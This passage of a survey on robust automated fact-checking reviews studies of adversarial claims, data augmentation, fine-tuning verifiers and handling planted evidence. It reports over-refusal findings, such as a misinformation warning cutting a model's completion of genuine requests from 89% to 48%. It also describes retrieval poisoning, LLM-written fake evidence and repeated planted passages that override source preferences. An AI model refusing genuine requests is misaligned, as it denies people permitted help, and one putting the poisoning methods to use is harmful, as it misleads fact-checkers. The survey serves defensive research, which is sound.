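Schuster and colleagues report a 10-point gain on adversarial claims. That matches the large model trained on VitaminC alone, which rose from 72.58% to 82.51% on the contest attacks but scored 20 points lower on ordinary FEVER claims. Training on both datasets is a much better tradeoff. The large model kept 8.4 points of the gain and lost only 0.4 points on FEVER. The small model gained 6.8 points on the attacks and lost 0.8 on FEVER. It also changed its verdict on 86% of contrastive pairs, up from 56%.

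The improvement depends on more than the amount of data. Adding MNLI's inference examples helped the small model slightly on the contest attacks and made the large one worse. In another experiment, the team kept the training set at 100,000 SUPPORTS and REFUTES pairs and varied how many came from VitaminC. Accuracy on both the contest attacks and the symmetric pairs rose with VitaminC's share.

The contest attacks are the fairest of the three hard tests for a model trained on VitaminC, because the other two resemble its training data. Annotators made the symmetric pairs in the same way as VitaminC's synthetic part, and the contrastive pairs come from VitaminC itself.

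BERT's results are harder to interpret. Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data raised its score on the contest attacks from 52.09% to 64.75% and left its FEVER accuracy at about 87%. But adding MNLI instead raised its FEVER accuracy by more than eight points, to 95.59%, while ALBERT gained less than one point. The BERT model trained only on FEVER may have had a poor training run, in which case some of the apparent gain from VitaminC is due to an unusually low baseline.

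### Claims that people wrote to fool each other

VitaminC's annotators worked from edits, whereas *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) collected hard claims through a game played by Google employees. One player writes a true or false claim from a Wikipedia page and marks the evidence. Another player sees two claims and has to spot the false one. The guesser can ask for evidence but loses points for each piece and for the time taken, and the writer receives those points. The writer earns nothing if the guess is wrong, so there is no reward for a claim that is impossible to judge.

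The game also shows writers which evidence a keyword search would find and highlights the words that help the search, which encourages writers to choose other words. One false claim is that critics faulted the novel *Sister Carrie* for taking the Lord's title in vain. According to the evidence, they faulted it for never mentioning God's name.

The labels of the resulting 12,968 claims are harder to guess without evidence than FEVER's. A claim-only model scored 61.9% on them, compared with 79.1% on FEVER without NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. With gold evidence, BERT scored 78.1% on the new claims and 93.3% on FEVER. BERT scored a similar 79.3% on the FEVER claims that the claim-only model got wrong, so much of the difference between the datasets seems to come from easy FEVER claims.

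Careful incentives didn't prevent every label error. The team examined 25 claims that guessers got wrong unusually often and removed three as incorrect. In a separate sample of 50 claims that both people and models had misjudged, two had the wrong label and two lacked necessary evidence. That 8% problem rate comes from the hardest claims, where errors are more likely, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower.

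In these experiments, BERT was trained and tested on the same dataset. The results show that the claims are hard, but not whether training on them would raise or lower a verifier's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims.

### Swapping details automatically

Paying people to write hundreds of thousands of examples is expensive, so several teams have automated the writing. *CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) starts from a claim-evidence pair labelled SUPPORTS, such as the claim that *Little Miss Sunshine* was filmed over 30 days and evidence that confirms it.

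1. A language model rewrites the claim to make it false, here by changing "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days". The original evidence should refute this new claim.
2. A program finds the words that changed, looks for the same words in the evidence and makes the same replacement there.
3. The edited evidence should now support the new claim and refute the original one. With the original pair, this makes a symmetric group of four examples.

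The program skips the evidence edit if more than three words changed, because longer replacements often produce nonsense. It still keeps the false claim with the original evidence. These claims appear only with the label REFUTES, so if the language model made them false by adding "not", they strengthen the link between "not" and REFUTES that the method is supposed to weaken.

Lee and colleagues infer the labels from the edits and report no manual check. The inference works when the edit changes the length of a film shoot, but not for every fact. If the language model turns "Shakira is Colombian" into "Shakira is Canadian", the method labels the new claim REFUTES, although FEVER's guidelines call for NOT ENOUGH INFO.

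The table shows BERT's average accuracy over five runs, in percent. The models can answer NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is never right on the Fool Me Twice claims, so scores there can fall below 50%.

| Added to the FEVER training data | FEVER | Symmetric pairs | Adversarial claims | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.15 | 58.77 | 49.66 | 40.81 |
| Claims with small random edits | 85.09 | 58.55 | 51.41 | 41.21 |
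| Paraphrased claims | 84.33 | 59.02 | 52.53 | 40.60 |
| CrossAug, false claims only | 85.70 | 61.00 | 51.96 | 43.06 |
| CrossAug, edited evidence only | 85.87 | 67.06 | 51.46 | 43.70 |
| CrossAug, both | 85.34 | 68.90 | 51.78 | 44.17 |

CrossAug raised accuracy by ten points on the symmetric pairs and lowered it by 0.8 points on ordinary claims. False claims alone added only two points. Most of the gain came from the edited evidence, which makes sense because the verifier is then trained on the same claim with opposite labels.

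Training on paraphrases, by contrast, did not improve accuracy on the symmetric pairs and lowered ordinary accuracy more than any other method in the table, but it gave the best score on the adversarial claims. Each kind of altered example seems to help mainly with the weakness it represents. Product of experts, the best of the methods in this comparison that change the training objective, scored 65.30% on the symmetric pairs and lost no accuracy on FEVER. It also did better than CrossAug on Fool Me Twice, at 46.69%.

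CrossAug has a clear advantage when training data are scarce. A verifier trained with it on about 2,400 FEVER examples, or 1% of the training set, scored higher on the symmetric pairs than an ordinary verifier trained on all of FEVER. With the same amount of data, product of experts helped little or not at all on most tests, probably because its bias-only model also needs data to learn the bias.

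### Claims that depend on several facts

Replacing a few words doesn't work well for a claim that combines facts from several pages. One such claim is that the Ford Fusion was introduced for the 2006 model year and that the 1997 Rookie of the Year in the CART racing series drives it in NASCAR. Only the evidence names this driver, Patrick Carpentier, so the program can't determine from an edit to the claim how to change the evidence about him.

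Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, therefore begin with the evidence. Their method, RACE, works like this for a true claim:

1. One model marks the words in the evidence that determine the verdict.
2. A program replaces a marked date, place or number with another of the same type, or swaps the names of people or organisations. It makes the same change throughout the evidence, so that the pieces still fit together.
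3. A RoBERTa verifier reads the original claim with the edited evidence. The method discards the edit unless the verdict is REFUTES.
4. A language model writes ten new claims based on the edited evidence.
5. The RoBERTa verifier reads each new claim with the original evidence. The method keeps those whose verdict has changed and then picks the one most like the original claim.

For a false claim, the method skips the editing and writes new claims that the original evidence supports.

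RACE's labels thus depend on a verifier, which may rely on shortcuts. Another classifier's predictions matched 84% of the labels before filtering and 95% after, but it was trained on the same dataset as the verifier that did the filtering, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. Some of the claims barely make sense. In one published example, Marmalade Atkins, a fictional character, directs a 1948 comedy in which Reg Presley "played Charlotte Coleman".

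The same classifier's predictions matched only 31% of the labels that CrossAug produced for these multi-step claims. That figure may somewhat understate CrossAug's performance, because in the published example CrossAug returned the claim unchanged, and Lee and colleagues' procedure discards such cases.

Zhu and colleagues added each kind of data to HoVer's training set, trained a RoBERTa verifier on the result, and tested it on several datasets. Accuracy on HoVer is the measure of ordinary accuracy here, because HoVer is the only one of those datasets that the verifier trained on.

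| Added to the HoVer training data | HoVer | FEVER | SciFact | Fool Me Twice | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.55 | 76.70 | 62.77 | 61.51 | 67.05 |
| CrossAug | 82.28 | 65.92 | 57.98 | 56.12 | 61.66 |
| Claims rewritten by ChatGPT | 80.13 | 77.77 | 60.64 | 50.74 | 68.14 |
| RACE, smaller language model | 83.15 | 75.05 | 65.43 | 62.19 | 66.50 |
| RACE, larger language model | 83.18 | 78.11 | 62.77 | 61.16 | 67.71 |

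RACE did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but its benefits elsewhere are small and inconsistent. Using a larger language model to write the claims turned a loss on FEVER into a gain and a gain on Fool Me Twice into a loss. The table does not report the spread between runs, and differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The scores on PolitiHop, the set of political claims, are consistent with a test of 119 claims, so RACE's apparent gain of about four points there would be only five claims.

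CrossAug's row shows how hard bad labels are to notice. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points on HoVer, the training dataset, but by almost 11 points on FEVER, so a developer who tested only on HoVer would have missed the damage.

*Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) later trained a language model verifier on RACE's edited examples. It also recorded which details had changed, which helped the model learn to point out where claim and evidence disagree.

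### Writing new pairs from scratch

CrossAug and RACE both alter existing pairs. In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead train a language model to write whole new pairs with fewer shortcuts.

They train a weak model on just 500 FEVER examples. If it confidently gets a training pair right, the pair probably contains a shortcut. They sort all the pairs into five groups by this confidence and tag each pair with its group. Then they train GPT-2 to write a claim and its evidence when given a tag and a label. Giving GPT-2 a tag from the two least biased groups should produce pairs that are hard for the weak model. They add the new pairs to the training set and repeat the process four more times.

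Always asking for the least biased group made the pairs repetitive. In many pairs, one text was the other with "not" added, which could become a new shortcut. Choosing at random between the two groups and retraining the weak model in each round made the pairs more varied.

No step in this process establishes that a label is correct. GPT-2 receives the label and writes a pair to fit it, and a filter then removes pairs in which a model has too little confidence. The filter probably catches many errors, but it can also remove hard pairs that are correctly labelled and keep mislabelled pairs when the model is confident in the wrong label.

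IBADR nevertheless has the best FEVER results of the three methods. It raised BERT's accuracy from 87.06% to 89.61% on ordinary claims, from 56.53% to 70.01% on the first version of the symmetric pairs, and from 63.84% to 72.61% on the second. Adding product of experts raised the symmetric scores by at most one more point and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points. IBADR leads CrossAug by only about one point on the symmetric pairs, and Wang and colleagues copied CrossAug's score from the earlier paper, so the two methods weren't tested under identical conditions.

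An experiment on MNLI suggests why ordinary accuracy rose. Without the tags, the ordinary synthetic pairs GPT-2 wrote raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 83.9% to 85.2%, and with the tags it reached 85.3%. On HANS, the word-overlap test, ordinary BERT scored 61.2%, compared with 63.1% without the tags and 71.7% with them. The extra data therefore accounts for nearly all the gain on ordinary examples, and choosing less biased pairs accounts for most of the gain in robustness. If FEVER behaves similarly, IBADR's gain on ordinary claims is little evidence of whether removing shortcuts helps there, but it shows that the larger training set can more than offset any loss.

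### Correcting a finished verifier

Fine-tuning a trained verifier takes less computation than retraining it from scratch. Here, fine-tuning means training the finished model a little longer on a small set of corrective examples. Thorne and Vlachos did this with about 700 symmetric pairs, less than 1% of the number of examples in FEVER, and kept the other 700 or so for testing.

To limit catastrophic forgetting, elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss:

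$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the corrective examples. Each $\theta_i$ is a model parameter, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value before fine-tuning. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's predictions on the original data depend on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If $F_i$ is 100 times larger for one parameter than for another, changing it by the same amount adds 100 times as much to the penalty. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the parameters that FEVER accuracy depends on least.

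Calculating $F_i$ exactly would be slow, so Thorne and Vlachos approximated it by squaring the gradients on a sample of examples. They compared the method with plain fine-tuning, with an equal penalty on every parameter, and with merging the 700 pairs into FEVER before training. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
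|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.88 | 74.77 | 88.12 | 78.34 |
| Merged data | 86.87 | 79.24 | 88.11 | 87.03 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.82 | 87.07 | 82.51 | 91.01 |
| Fine-tuned, equal penalty | 79.90 | 86.66 | 83.14 | 90.98 |
| Fine-tuned, elastic weight consolidation | 82.23 | 85.11 | 85.12 | 89.63 |

Plain fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 12.3 points but lowered its accuracy on FEVER by 8.1. Elastic weight consolidation recovered 3.4 of the points lost on FEVER but reduced the gain on the symmetric pairs by 2.0. A penalty applied equally to all parameters recovered only about one point, so it matters which parameters the penalty protects.

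Merging looks better than the paper's emphasis on fine-tuning suggests. It did not measurably reduce accuracy on FEVER, and it improved RoBERTa's accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 8.7 points, against 12.7 for fine-tuning, although the result varied by 2.3 points between runs. Compared with merging, elastic weight consolidation raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 2.6 points on the symmetric pairs but lowered it by 3.0 on FEVER. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the system will encounter altered claims.

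Thorne and Vlachos attribute the smaller gain from merging to the 700 altered examples having little influence among hundreds of thousands of others. Repeating them during training would give them more weight. Schuster and colleagues repeated the smaller dataset when they mixed VitaminC with others, and they also had far more altered examples. Their mixture lowered FEVER accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that a developer who can retrain from scratch should normally mix the data.

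### The missing third label

The corrective pairs include no NOT ENOUGH INFO examples, so a model can lower its loss during fine-tuning by no longer predicting that label. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this mismatch with FEVER. A third of the ordinary test claims are labeled NOT ENOUGH INFO. If BERT's entire 8.1-point drop in accuracy came from these claims, about a quarter of them would have gone from right to wrong after fine-tuning.

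A more extreme case supports the explanation. Thorne and Vlachos also fine-tuned an ESIM model for natural language inference on examples about antonyms, all labeled "contradiction". Its accuracy on MNLI fell almost to the level of guessing, because it had learned to answer "contradiction" every time. When they used examples about numbers, with a more balanced mix of labels, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 75.4%, or to 76.8% with elastic weight consolidation.

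Some of the forgetting may therefore come from a flaw in the corrective set, which developers could fix more directly by including NOT ENOUGH INFO examples. But having all three labels isn't enough. About 14% of VitaminC's training pairs are NOT ENOUGH INFO, and a model trained on VitaminC alone still lost 20 points on FEVER. The examples also have to resemble the ordinary ones. In VitaminC, the evidence in a NOT ENOUGH INFO pair is often an earlier or later version of the right sentence, while in FEVER experiments it is usually some other sentence from a related article.

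### The Pareto frontier

No fine-tuned version of BERT in the table beats another on both tests. To show that one method is better overall, Thorne and Vlachos varied each method's settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and plotted every resulting model by its two scores. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both tests and better on one. The models that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best symmetric score a method can reach at each level of FEVER accuracy.

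For both BERT and ESIM, elastic weight consolidation gave a larger gain on the symmetric pairs than plain fine-tuning did for the same loss of FEVER accuracy. Combining fine-tuning with product of experts or debiased focal loss improved this trade-off further.

The frontier also shows that the losses in the table are larger than a developer who cared about both scores would have to accept. Thorne and Vlachos chose the table's settings by accuracy on the corrective examples alone, and a gentler setting would have reduced FEVER accuracy less.

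The corrective pairs and the symmetric test pairs come from the same small collection, so whatever the settings, some of the gain in symmetric scores may come from learning the style of that collection's invented evidence. CrossAug's results give reason for concern, since it gained ten points on symmetric pairs but only two on adversarial claims.

### An opponent that learns during training

None of the altered examples so far changed in response to the final verifier during its training. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector against a language model that does adapt. In each of five rounds, the language model changes facts in 500 real news articles, and the detector trains on the resulting fakes and 500 other real articles. Before the next round, the language model receives a written critique of its fakes and examples of those that fooled the detector.

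The detector reads a whole article, with three retrieved news passages as background, and decides whether it is real or fake, which is a different task from claim verification. It has no NOT ENOUGH INFO label and doesn't have to decide which statement is false. All the fakes are machine-written, so writing style could help identify them. But the detector did much worse without the retrieved passages, which suggests that style doesn't help much.

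Ma and colleagues compared this with training against a language model that doesn't adapt, using the same total number of fakes. The scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random real article as more likely to be real than a random fake one. Guessing scores 50%. Each cell shows the score on the main benchmark, then the score on fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which wasn't used in training.

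| Language model that wrote the training fakes | Not adapting, one training stage | Not adapting, five rounds | Adapting, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.64 / 58.76 | 71.36 / 63.88 | 74.18 / 69.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.29 / 65.94 | 68.30 / 63.15 | 75.13 / 69.35 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.10 / 64.90 | 69.90 / 66.52 | 75.58 / 69.59 |

The adapting opponent produced the best detector in every case, beating the better of the other two methods by 2.8 to 5.7 points on the main benchmark and by 3.1 to 5.3 points on the unfamiliar fakes. That consistency is encouraging, although Ma and colleagues haven't measured how much the results vary between runs.

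These scores can't be used to measure how much accuracy the method loses on ordinary inputs. Every fake in the benchmark is an attempt to deceive a detector, so there is no ordinary set for comparison. ROC-AUC also measures only how well the detector ranks articles. A newsroom would have to pick a cutoff for flagging them, and the scores don't measure how many real articles the detector would wrongly flag at that cutoff.

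### Refusing false messages without refusing true ones

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does measure the loss of performance on genuine inputs, but for AI assistants that act on messages. The assistant receives a notice, such as a request for payment or a change of schedule, and can use simulated tools to carry it out. The notice comes with no evidence, and the outcome is an action instead of a verdict.

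Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained to refuse the requests in 249 false notices and carry out those in 249 genuine ones. A control version of each model was trained only on genuine notices. The test used 204 real deceptions, taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, and 203 genuine requests. In half the tests, the model first had to rate how credible the notice was. The results are percentages, and the trained models' figures are averages over three runs.

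| Model | Acted on a false message: untrained / genuine only / both | Completed a genuine request: untrained / genuine only / both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5 / 97.2 / 27.3 | 97.5 / 99.5 / 96.6 |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2 / 97.9 / 70.9 | 97.5 / 99.5 / 99.3 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8 / 98.7 / 15.5 | 97.5 / 99.3 / 83.9 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6 / 98.7 / 43.8 | 97.5 / 99.5 / 99.0 |

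The control models show the missing-label problem again. Their training included no refusals, and afterwards they acted on nearly every false message. Training on both kinds of notice sharply reduced harmful actions when the assistant had to give a rating first. Llama still completed almost as many genuine requests as before, but Gemma's completion rate fell from 97.5% to 83.9%.

Without the rating, Gemma completed 99% of genuine requests but acted on almost three times as many false ones. The same trained model can be cautious or compliant depending on whether it is asked for a rating first, so testing only one of these procedures would give the wrong idea of how much the training harms performance on genuine requests or protects against false ones. Llama's improvement without the rating was unstable across the three runs, and Kanaan and colleagues can't rule out that it is zero.

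The training experiment measures whether the models still act on genuine information, but not whether they rate it as less credible. Other experiments in the paper, which change the prompt instead of the model, show that credibility ratings and actions do not always change together. An irrelevant message placed before the task lowered a larger Gemma model's credibility ratings by 0.19 on a seven-point scale for machine-written items and by 0.30 for genuine ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart.

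A simple warning about misinformation could also make models complete fewer genuine requests. On a set of invented notices, it reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but its completion of genuine requests fell from 89% to 48%. For Llama, the warning reduced harmful actions from 75% to 53% and completion of genuine requests from 96% to 78%. Training Llama on matched false and genuine notices gave more protection with a much smaller loss of genuine completions, although the tests used different messages and the training covered the same tools as the test.

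## Can a verifier resist false evidence without ignoring true evidence?

A verifier can't reliably resist false evidence without ignoring true evidence if it has only the claim and the evidence, because a planted falsehood and a genuine update can be worded identically. It needs further information, such as how stable its answer was beforehand, who published the text or the content of other passages. Each produced modest gains in experiments from 2025 and 2026. In one test, the best of seven language models still abandoned 28% of its confident, correct verdicts after reading false evidence and kept 59% of its confident mistakes after reading accurate evidence.

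### The same sentence, true or planted

One edit in VitaminC raised reported Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. A language model might have learned the older figure in training and then have to judge the claim that sales have passed 5 million, with the edited sentence as retrieved evidence.

| | Sales really rose | Somebody invented the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict on the claim | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
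| Verifier that follows the evidence | Right | Wrong |
| Verifier that relies on the older figure | Wrong | Right |

The input is the same in both columns, so any verdict the model gives is wrong in one of them. Training on contrastive pairs makes a verifier behave more like the middle row.

Which row is better depends on how often the evidence is false. If a verifier reads perfectly, and a share $q$ of its claims come with evidence that reverses the correct verdict, following the evidence is right on $1-q$ of them. Ignoring the evidence is right as often as the model's memory is, say on a share $a$. Memory wins only when

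$$a>1-q.$$

A verifier whose memory is right 65% of the time would gain accuracy by ignoring the evidence only if more than 35% of claims had falsified evidence. Following the evidence is therefore clearly better on ordinary traffic. But an attacker chooses which claims to target, and the share of those with falsified evidence, $q$, may be close to 1.

Models also seem to resist evidence most when it concerns the facts most likely to need an update. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in question answering, text in the prompt influenced models' answers least for facts that change over time.

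### Seven models that had already made up an answer

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured both kinds of error. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a language model retrieved text to work from.) They first asked each model for a verdict several times without evidence. They counted the model as confident if all its answers agreed and unsure otherwise. They then compared the answers with the correct labels, which gave four categories based on whether the model was confident or unsure and right or wrong.

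Each model then received evidence that contradicted its answer. This evidence was accurate if the model had been wrong and counterfactual if it had been right. GPT-4o made the counterfactual versions by either swapping a key name or detail or rewriting the passage to contradict the original. The claims came from three collections of published fact-checks. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Kept a right verdict against false evidence: confident / unsure | Corrected a wrong verdict with true evidence: confident / unsure |
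|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7 / 44.1 | 40.8 / 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 / 48.5 | 43.7 / 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 49.4 / 48.8 | 42.8 / 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 / 60.8 | 29.8 / 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6 / 55.8 | 26.4 / 27.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 / 25.3 | 24.7 / 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 / 33.0 | 30.8 / 40.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 was the only model that corrected its confident mistakes when shown true evidence more often than it abandoned its confident right answers when shown false evidence (41% against 28%). Gemini's two rates were equal. Llama 3 8B corrected 31% of its confident mistakes and abandoned 70% of its confident right answers. Mistral kept 71.6% of its confident right answers, but it was both confident and right on only 5% of the claims.

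A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor predictor of how well it handled evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of claims and DeepSeek-V3 on 64.2%. After reading false evidence, each was right on about 45% of all claims.

As in earlier tests of edited evidence, a model is scored as failing if it reads a false passage correctly and follows it. The low correction rates are stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, although some of the accurate evidence may not have been enough to settle the claim, and models could answer only true or false.

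A separate test used 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's current-events pages about events in 2024 and 2025. The events all happened after the models' training data ended, and the models had rejected the claims when given no evidence. With accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B accepted 97% of them and Qwen3-32B 89%. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 57%, GPT-4o-mini 56% and Mistral 36%. Gemini and Phi-4 each accepted about a quarter.

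Llama's result may overstate its ability, because every claim in this test is true and a model that answered "true" whenever it saw any evidence would score 100%. The same tendency would help explain why Llama changed so many right answers in the other test, since most of the claims it had confidently judged correctly were false.

In these results, greater resistance to false evidence did not always come with an equal loss of openness to true evidence. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini accepted new facts equally often, but DeepSeek-V3 kept far more of its right answers. Phi-4 was mediocre on one measure and poor on the other. Size also seems to help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model handled the conflict much better than the smaller models in its family.

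### Choosing the steadier answer

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose needs no further training. It asks the model for a verdict $K$ times from memory and $K$ times with the evidence, and each time records the probability $p$ that the model gives to "true". The binary entropy $H(p)$ is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when $p$ is 0.5. The instability of each set of answers is

$$J=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}H(p^{(i)}),$$

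where $\bar p$ is the average probability. If $p$ is 0.9 every time, $J$ is 0. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, $J$ is about 0.53. The method uses the answer from memory when

$$J_{\text{memory}}-J_{\text{evidence}}\le\tau,$$

with $\tau$ set between −0.08 and −0.06 on separate validation data. Otherwise it uses the answer based on the evidence.

This rule can't reject a planted passage that misleads the model consistently, however steady the model's memory was. $J$ can't be negative, so if the evidence produces nearly the same probability every time, the difference can't fall below $\tau$ and the method always follows the evidence.

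The next table shows accuracy in percent with $K=5$. The overall score averages accuracy with false evidence and accuracy with true evidence, so a model that read the evidence perfectly and always followed it would score 50%. The last column shows each model's accuracy from memory in the main experiment.

| Model | Remedy: false / true evidence | Remedy, overall | Best other method, overall | Memory alone |
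|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 / 67.1 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Phi-4 | 52.4 / 63.6 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 42.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.2 / 63.0 | 57.1 | 50.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.8 / 69.1 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 / 65.0 | 58.1 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0 / 65.2 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 61.3 |

The method scored highest on four of the six models, but its scores are low. No model scored above 70% when given true evidence. If the claims were similar to those in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B would have done far better by ignoring all the evidence, true and false. That wouldn't work for recent events, which the model has no useful memory of.

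### Persuasive fabrications and ordinary bad sources

More capable models can still be misled by false evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven model configurations, including GPT-5, on 4,800 false claims with fabricated evidence that was hard to disprove. The models rated each claim's credibility from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with it. Its average was only 1.72 with cruder fabrications, which the team hadn't revised to remove obvious conflicts with known facts. Qwen-Turbo gave the subtlest claims 3.36 when it answered directly and 4.05 when it reasoned first.

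Some of that rise is reasonable. The claims distorted details of news articles, the models may have had no information about the events, and the test supplied no true article to compare with the false one. A human reader with the same information might also find the claim more credible. The experiment is better evidence that models can't detect a careful fabrication than that they override correct information they already have.

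Wan and colleagues then had another model write a warning about the intent behind the evidence, and the rating model read this warning first. GPT-5's rating fell to between 2.81 and 3.51, depending on which model wrote the warning. But all the evidence was fabricated, so the lower ratings could come from a general distrust of evidence, whether true or false. When Kanaan and colleagues gave AI assistants a simple warning about misinformation, the assistants also completed fewer genuine requests.

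Retrieved evidence can make a verifier less accurate even when nobody has planted it. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and searched Reddit posts for evidence. All eight models did worse with the retrieved posts than with none. With five posts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 70.0% to 57.8%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell only from 63.7% to 63.1%.

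When the models read only misleading posts, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%. This drop is partly a result of how the posts were chosen, because Zeng and colleagues called a post misleading if it had caused GPT-4 to give the wrong verdict. The losses with ordinary retrieval don't have this problem, but they depend on an unusually poor source and on well-known claims whose verdicts the models may have memorised. Nearly three quarters of the posts collected from that source were irrelevant to the claim.

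Usmanova and colleagues also found that a leading closed model did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. On AVeriTeC, an agent that searched repeatedly did better than a single search, but still far below what is possible with the right evidence.

### Who published it?

In the Prius example, knowing whether the new figure came from Toyota's accounts or an anonymous edit would help tell the two columns apart. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested how much knowing the source helps. They ran Google searches on 3,180 fact-checked claims and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 judged that some pages supported the claim and others refuted it. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

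Accuracy is a bad measure here because about 80% of the 611 claims are false, so a verifier that rejects every claim is about 80% accurate. A majority vote among the passages had the same accuracy and a macro F1 of about 46, so it gained almost nothing from the evidence. The table shows macro F1 on these claims when the source information came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets.

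| Use of the source ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from unreliable sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank pages from credible sources higher | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put a description of the source beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Giving the model a description of the source when it writes its answer gained about two points. Using credibility to rank pages lost three points, probably because the most credible page often isn't the one that addresses the claim. Ge and colleagues add that strict filtering can remove a misleading report that the model needs in order to understand what the other pages are disputing. Reputation is also a coarse signal, since the rating site flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable.

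Models respond to source labels without being trained to, but repeating a claim can override the labels. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Most models favoured a government agency or newspaper over a named person or a social media user. When the social media user's table appeared twice, every model switched to the repeated version, even though both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users as its sources, the models still favoured the government, so the switch was due to the repeated text rather than the number of people behind it.

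That is a serious weakness against an attacker who can plant many similar passages. Schuster, Gautam and Markert reduced it by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and by adding an instruction to consider credibility. Together, the training and the instruction cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. However, the repeats were exact copies, which a developer could delete. Nobody has shown that the training works on ten paraphrases of the same falsehood.

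### Filtering out the passages that don't fit

Another approach removes suspect text before the verifier reads it. Alamgir Qazi, John McCrae and Jamal Nasir proposed a filter called GLAD in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. They tested it on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, two collections of real claims with web reports as evidence. RAWFC has three verdicts, 1,612 training claims and about 248,000 evidence sentences. LIAR-RAW has six verdicts, from "pants on fire" to "true", with 10,065 training claims and about 627,000 sentences.

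For every training claim, the language model Gemma 3 12B wrote five false sentences that supported a particular wrong verdict. For example, one true claim is that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors during the pandemic. One of the false sentences described internal audits that had found no such appeal.

Qazi and colleagues added these sentences only to the training evidence and left the validation and test evidence clean. The experiment therefore measures the effect of poisoning, as NIST defines it, rather than the effect of a planted article that an already trained verifier retrieves. The training labels stayed correct, so the verifier learned from true claims paired with evidence that contradicted them. It could have learned to discount contradicting evidence, or to treat it as a sign that a claim is true, and then misread the clean evidence in the test.

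GLAD works on the 20 sentences that the retriever returns for a claim:

1. The retriever has already turned each sentence into a vector, or embedding, that represents its meaning. GLAD computes the average similarity between a sentence's vector $v_i$ and the other 19:

$$\text{coh}(e_i)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(v_i,v_j),\qquad k=20.$$

A low value makes a sentence suspect, because false evidence should match the claim but clash with the rest of the evidence. The method then sorts the sentences into three clusters by the words and two-word phrases they contain, and treats the largest cluster as legitimate. A sentence's word-pattern score is 0.6 times its distance from the centre of the largest cluster, plus 0.4 times the share of sentences outside its own cluster. The method then rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, averages them and passes the ten least suspect sentences to the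 verifier.

TrustRAG splits the retrieved vectors into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. RAGDefender combines word clusters with a measure of isolation and treats the densest cluster as suspect, which makes sense if planted passages resemble each other more than genuine ones do.

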